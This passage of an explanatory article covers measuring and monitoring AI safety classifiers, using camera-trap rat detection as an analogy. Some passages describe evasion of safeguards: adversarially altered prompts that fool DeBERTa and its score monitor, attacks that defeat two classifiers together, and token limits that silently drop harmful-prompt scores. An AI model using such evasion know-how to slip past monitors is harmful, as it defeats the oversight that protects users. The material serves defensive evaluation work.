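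The 6.6% miss rate is also for native mice, the rodents in the classifier's training images. Brenner and colleagues point out that they can't formally measure recall for rats on the island unless rats arrive. They expect the classifier to do well based on their experience with rat pictures from the mainland, where the backgrounds differ.

### Choosing a threshold from local labels

When a site does have positives, the tester can use them to set its threshold. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold so that the expected false-negative rate on new cases stays within a limit. The team uses the highest threshold at which

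(misses among the labelled positives + 1) ÷ (labelled positives + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen positive as a miss. With 99 labelled positives and a limit of 5%, the threshold can miss up to four of them. With a limit of 1% it can't miss any, so it has to be just below the lowest score among the 99. With fewer than 99 positives, the only way to guarantee the 1% limit is to raise an alarm on everything.

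The guarantee covers the average over many sets of labelled cases. If many teams each set a threshold just below the lowest score among their own 99 positives, their false-negative rates would average 1%, but about 37% of teams would have a rate above 1%. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own rate is below 1% needs 299 positives, all scoring above the threshold, which is the same number needed for a test with no misses.

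Conformal risk control assumes that the new cases and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning the two groups differ only by chance. Pooling data from several sites or customers can satisfy this assumption and still leave one of them badly protected. For example, if 80% of positives come from customers where the classifier misses 1% and the rest come from a customer where it misses 21%, the overall miss rate is 5%. People who learn from failed attempts break the assumption, because they choose their next request to get past the threshold.

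Leong's tests of a related method show how badly the guarantee can fail. The method gives each record a set of possible labels that should include the true one 90% of the time. For Llama Guard 3, the sets included the true label for 89% of records before the traffic changed, but for only 17.5% when the new records were paraphrased harmful prompts. This test was extreme, because every calibration record was harmless and every new one was harmful. But a team that calibrates on ordinary traffic, which contains almost no harms, could make a similar mistake.

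A standard repair gives more weight to the calibration records that most resemble the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, it recovered at most 10 percentage points. The model that estimated the resemblance separated the old records from the new ones perfectly, so it gave every old record the same minimum weight. The repair worked better when Leong compressed each record's internal features to 32 numbers. Llama Guard's figure on a set of jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

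### Uncertain cases and confident mistakes

A system can also have two thresholds and send the cases between them to human reviewers. If wrongly blocking a user costs £20 and a review costs £5, blocking without a review is cheaper when p is above 75%, because (1 − p) × £20 is then less than £5. With the earlier costs, the system would block records above 75%, send those between 1 in 10,000 and 75% to reviewers, and allow the rest.

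Human reviewers can correct only the cases sent to them. In SatoyamaCT, reviewing the least certain half of the images would have caught about three-quarters of the errors, but the rest were in the more certain half. Safety classifiers also make confident mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) found in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a classifier's final score is a poor guide to which "safe" verdicts are wrong, and they propose using its internal state instead.

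Two small trained probes estimate the chance that a verdict is wrong under the operator's written policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a miss, and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a false alarm. When a verdict is more likely to be wrong than right, the system reverses it.

In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items the classifiers missed. For Llama Guard 3, it caught 70% of the misses on one dataset, and the false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. On the other dataset, it caught 35%, and the false-positive rate fell from 4.1% to 2.6%. Probes that used only the final score caught fewer misses in every comparison, by 9 to 49 percentage points.

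GPT-5-Nano, a language model, supplied the labels for both training and scoring, so some of the gain may come from learning how that model labels. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels, average agreement improved in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. The 50% cut-off treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A team that cares more about misses could reverse "safe" verdicts at a much lower estimated chance of error, or send them to reviewers.

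### What a change in scores can reveal

After launch, a team can compare the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones without labelling anything. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = largest gap between F_new(x) and F_old(x)

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. D is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

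A change in D can reveal a new customer, a broken text converter or a flood of unusual requests, but not a loss of recall on rare harms. Suppose everyone who sends harmful requests in the million-record example starts using code words, and recall falls from 90% to zero. The number of alarms falls from about 5,090 to 5,000, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation of about 70 either way. D can't rise by more than 0.0001, because only one score in 10,000 has changed. In one of Leong's set-ups, the monitor raised an alarm only when D exceeded 0.187.

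Leong ran 800 tests of such a monitor, using four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 changed prompts, most of them harmful. In 694 tests (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. In the other 106, it either raised its alarm before the change or also gave a false alarm on the matching stream. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

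Leong cautions that these tests measured whether the monitor detected an artificial change in scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate. The changes were also very large compared with rare harms. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts were different, at least 20% had to be different for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also set off the monitor. Leong took a monitor calibrated on a single source and gave it a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, programming and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of creative writing. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong tested only one classifier, so the size of the increase may differ for others.

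A successful attack can make scores look more normal. When Leong used 22 prompts altered to fool the classifier DeBERTa, most of their scores became indistinguishable from those of harmless prompts, and DeBERTa's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing the scores of two classifiers worked better. In a larger test, disagreement with Llama Guard exposed 37 of the 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, and disagreement with a third classifier exposed 46. But an attacker with full access to both classifiers can target them together. In a test on two related models, both scored the prompt as safe after 11 of 20 such attacks, although some of those prompts had fooled at least one model before the attack.

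### Monitoring the estimated errors

Regime-Conditional Verification monitors the probes' estimates of error instead of the classifier's scores. It uses a cumulative sum test, which keeps a running total of suspicious verdicts and subtracts the number expected in normal traffic:

new total = larger of 0 and (old total + suspicious verdicts − allowance)

The total stays near zero while traffic is normal. If suspicious verdicts become slightly more common and stay that way, the total grows until it triggers an alarm.

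Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. They added one category at a time to recorded traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. By then about 420 items from that category would already have gone through. The monitor also gave 14 false alarms in 90 streams of unchanged traffic.

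A simple monitor of the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, typically when the harm made up 13.4% of traffic, and gave no false alarms in the 90 unchanged streams. The probes' advantage is therefore small if the team wants only an alarm. A harm that makes up 11.5% of traffic is over 1,000 times as common as the one in the million-record example, so neither result is evidence that a monitor would detect a rare harm.

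The probes are more useful after the alarm, because the team can retrain them on a few hundred fresh labels without changing the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu got the system back to within five percentage points of its earlier recall and false-positive rate in 79 of 100 cases, using at most four rounds of 300 training labels. But the update raised recall in only 44 of the 79, so in many cases the old probes were probably already good enough. Each check used 300 labels, so the recall estimate had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the allowed drop.

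Repeated changes can also make the monitor less sensitive. In one experiment, Sandoval and Topcu added several categories one after another, and after each repair the monitor treated the new mixture as normal. Two later categories, fraud and material harm, caused no alarm. The procedure collects labels only after an alarm, so nobody could check whether those two changes were harmless.

### When to sample below the threshold again

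Since neither kind of monitor can measure recall, the team has to label a new sample of records below the threshold. Reasons to do so include an alarm from a monitor, a new customer group or language, a change in policy, and an update to the classifier or to the AI model it protects.

Beery described to Warren how an update can cause errors that earlier tests had ruled out. A new version of the species classifier at Wildlife Insights, an online platform for camera-trap pictures, began labelling deer, dogs and cows as domestic cats. Its new training data included a large urban project that had many cats and used only Bushnell cameras, so the model had learned to treat the orange Bushnell logo as a sign of a cat. The team had tested earlier versions for the effect of logos and found no problem.

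The team should also sample on a fixed schedule, because some changes won't trigger an alarm or coincide with an update. Beery expects a camera-trap model to do worse each season than the last. The sampling interval depends on how long the team could accept an unnoticed failure. If the limit is three months, and labelling the sample and fixing the classifier take one month, the team has to sample at least every two months.

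Each sample also has to be large enough to show a change. The team needs about 200 independent positives in each sample, old and new, to have an 80% chance of noticing that recall has fallen from 90% to 80%. A smaller sample might still reveal a total failure on one kind of harm.

### What silence means

A long period without alarms is reassuring only if the system would probably have raised one. Let sensitivity be the chance that a survey or monitoring period detects a hazard that is present. If there are no false detections, Bayes' rule gives

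P(present, given no detection) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (prior × (1 − sensitivity) + 1 − prior)

Suppose there is a 10% prior chance that rats are on an island. If a survey with 90% sensitivity finds none, the chance falls to 1.1%. If the sensitivity is only 50%, the chance falls to 5.3%.

Biologists face this calculation when they decide whether an eradication is complete. They can also weigh the cost of another survey against the cost of stopping too early. Suppose leaving a rat behind would cost $3 million and each survey costs $20,000. If one survey with 90% sensitivity finds nothing and leaves a 1.1% chance that a rat remains, the expected loss is about $33,000. A second survey would reduce that by about $30,000, so it is worth doing. If it also finds nothing, the expected loss falls to about $3,300, so the search can stop.

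The calculation for the second survey assumes that the two surveys miss rats independently. *Reliable detection of low-density Pacific rats by using camera trapping* describes farmland where rats were present but no device detected any. Repeating such a survey adds no information. If there is a 20% chance that the equipment can't detect the animals at all, and the prior probability that rats are present is 10%, that probability can't fall below about 2.2%, however many surveys find nothing. A safety classifier has the same problem with harms in a language or code it can't recognise.

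Earlier detections of the same animal are good evidence of sensitivity. FutureFive describes a search in which about 50 cameras tracked a single rat and filmed it eating bait over four days in August. The cameras found no sign of it after 8 August, and a trained dog later found nothing, so officials declared the rat dead. Because the cameras had recently filmed this rat, their failure to detect it again was much stronger evidence of its death than the same result from untested cameras would have been.

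The time a survey needs also varies by species. On Santa Cruz Island, the cameras took an average of 21 days to record their first fox and 151 days to record their first spotted skunk. Three months without a skunk would therefore be weak evidence that there were none. One camera was offline for almost seven months because plants had blocked its antenna, so it would not have sent pictures of any rats that walked past during that time.

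Safety monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. Leong limited three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, to 16 tokens each. None of them produced a valid safety score in 100 attempts, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit, and the software recorded a default score for each empty reply. With OpenAI's o3, harmless prompts needed a limit of about 46 tokens to get a valid score half the time, while harmful prompts with an attack attached needed about 117. A limit between the two could therefore lose mostly the scores for harmful prompts. An early version of the wildlife alerting system had a similar fault. It opened a picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal and sent no alert.

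A team can catch such faults by regularly sending a staged harmful case through the live system and checking that the alarm reaches a reviewer. Staged cases also give a rough estimate of sensitivity, although real harms may be harder to detect.

New rats can also arrive after a survey, just as new users can arrive after a quiet month. If there is a 2% chance of an arrival each month and monthly monitoring has a sensitivity of 50%, the chance that rats are present never falls below about 2%, however many months pass without a detection. Although a team can declare an eradication complete, it has to keep monitoring a product for as long as people use it.

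### A launch rule stated in advance

Before the final test, the team should write down which slices it will test, the highest false-negative rate it will accept in each, and what it will do if a slice exceeds that rate. Otherwise people will feel pressure to relax a limit once they see the results. The table is an invented example.

| Slice | Highest acceptable false-negative rate | Positives | Misses allowed | If the slice fails |
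|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete requests for weapons instructions | 1% | 437 | 0 | Don't launch |
| Partial requests | 10% | 79 | 2 | Lower the threshold and add reviewers |
| Indonesian | 5% | 160 | 2 | Launch without Indonesian |
| Long conversations | 5% | 160 | 2 | Limit conversation length |

The numbers of positives allow a 1.25% risk of passing a bad slice in each of the four slices, which keeps the total risk of passing any bad slice at or below 5%. If a failure in any slice stopped the whole launch, a 5% risk in each would be enough, because a launch with a bad slice could go ahead only if that slice passed by luck. The numbers assume independent positives, so the team needs more positives if many come from the same customer or the same copied prompt.

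A good classifier can fail the test by chance, so the rule should specify whether the team may retest. If it allows retests, it should require new positives for each one.

Official guidance supports this approach but doesn't set the numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, document the evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes setting thresholds on the measurements, so that the results can determine whether a developer launches a system.

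*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a decision for a hypothetical developer. The developer sets a limit on expected harm, such as deaths per year, and doesn't launch an AI system that exceeds it. Red-teamers keep testing the safeguards after launch, and the developer fixes them or restricts access before the estimated risk reaches the limit. The developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, because a fix could take that long in this example.

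Their main measurement is the time red-teamers need to get harmful requests answered, which a model converts into expected harm. This is a better measure than a false-negative rate for people who deliberately try to evade the safeguards, so a team could add a minimum red-teaming time to the weapons row of the table. But the conversion relies partly on experts' judgements of how long people would spend on an attack. A limit on misses in each slice needs no such model, and it can reveal a failure in one language that might not show up in an estimate of total harm.

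There is less guidance on what to do after launch. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for more advice on how to monitor AI systems in use. A team can at least apply its launch rule again to each new sample below the threshold. If the upper bound for Indonesian rises above 5%, for example, the team would withdraw the product in Indonesian until it had fixed the classifier and tested it on new positives. The rule should name who can order the withdrawal and set a deadline for it.
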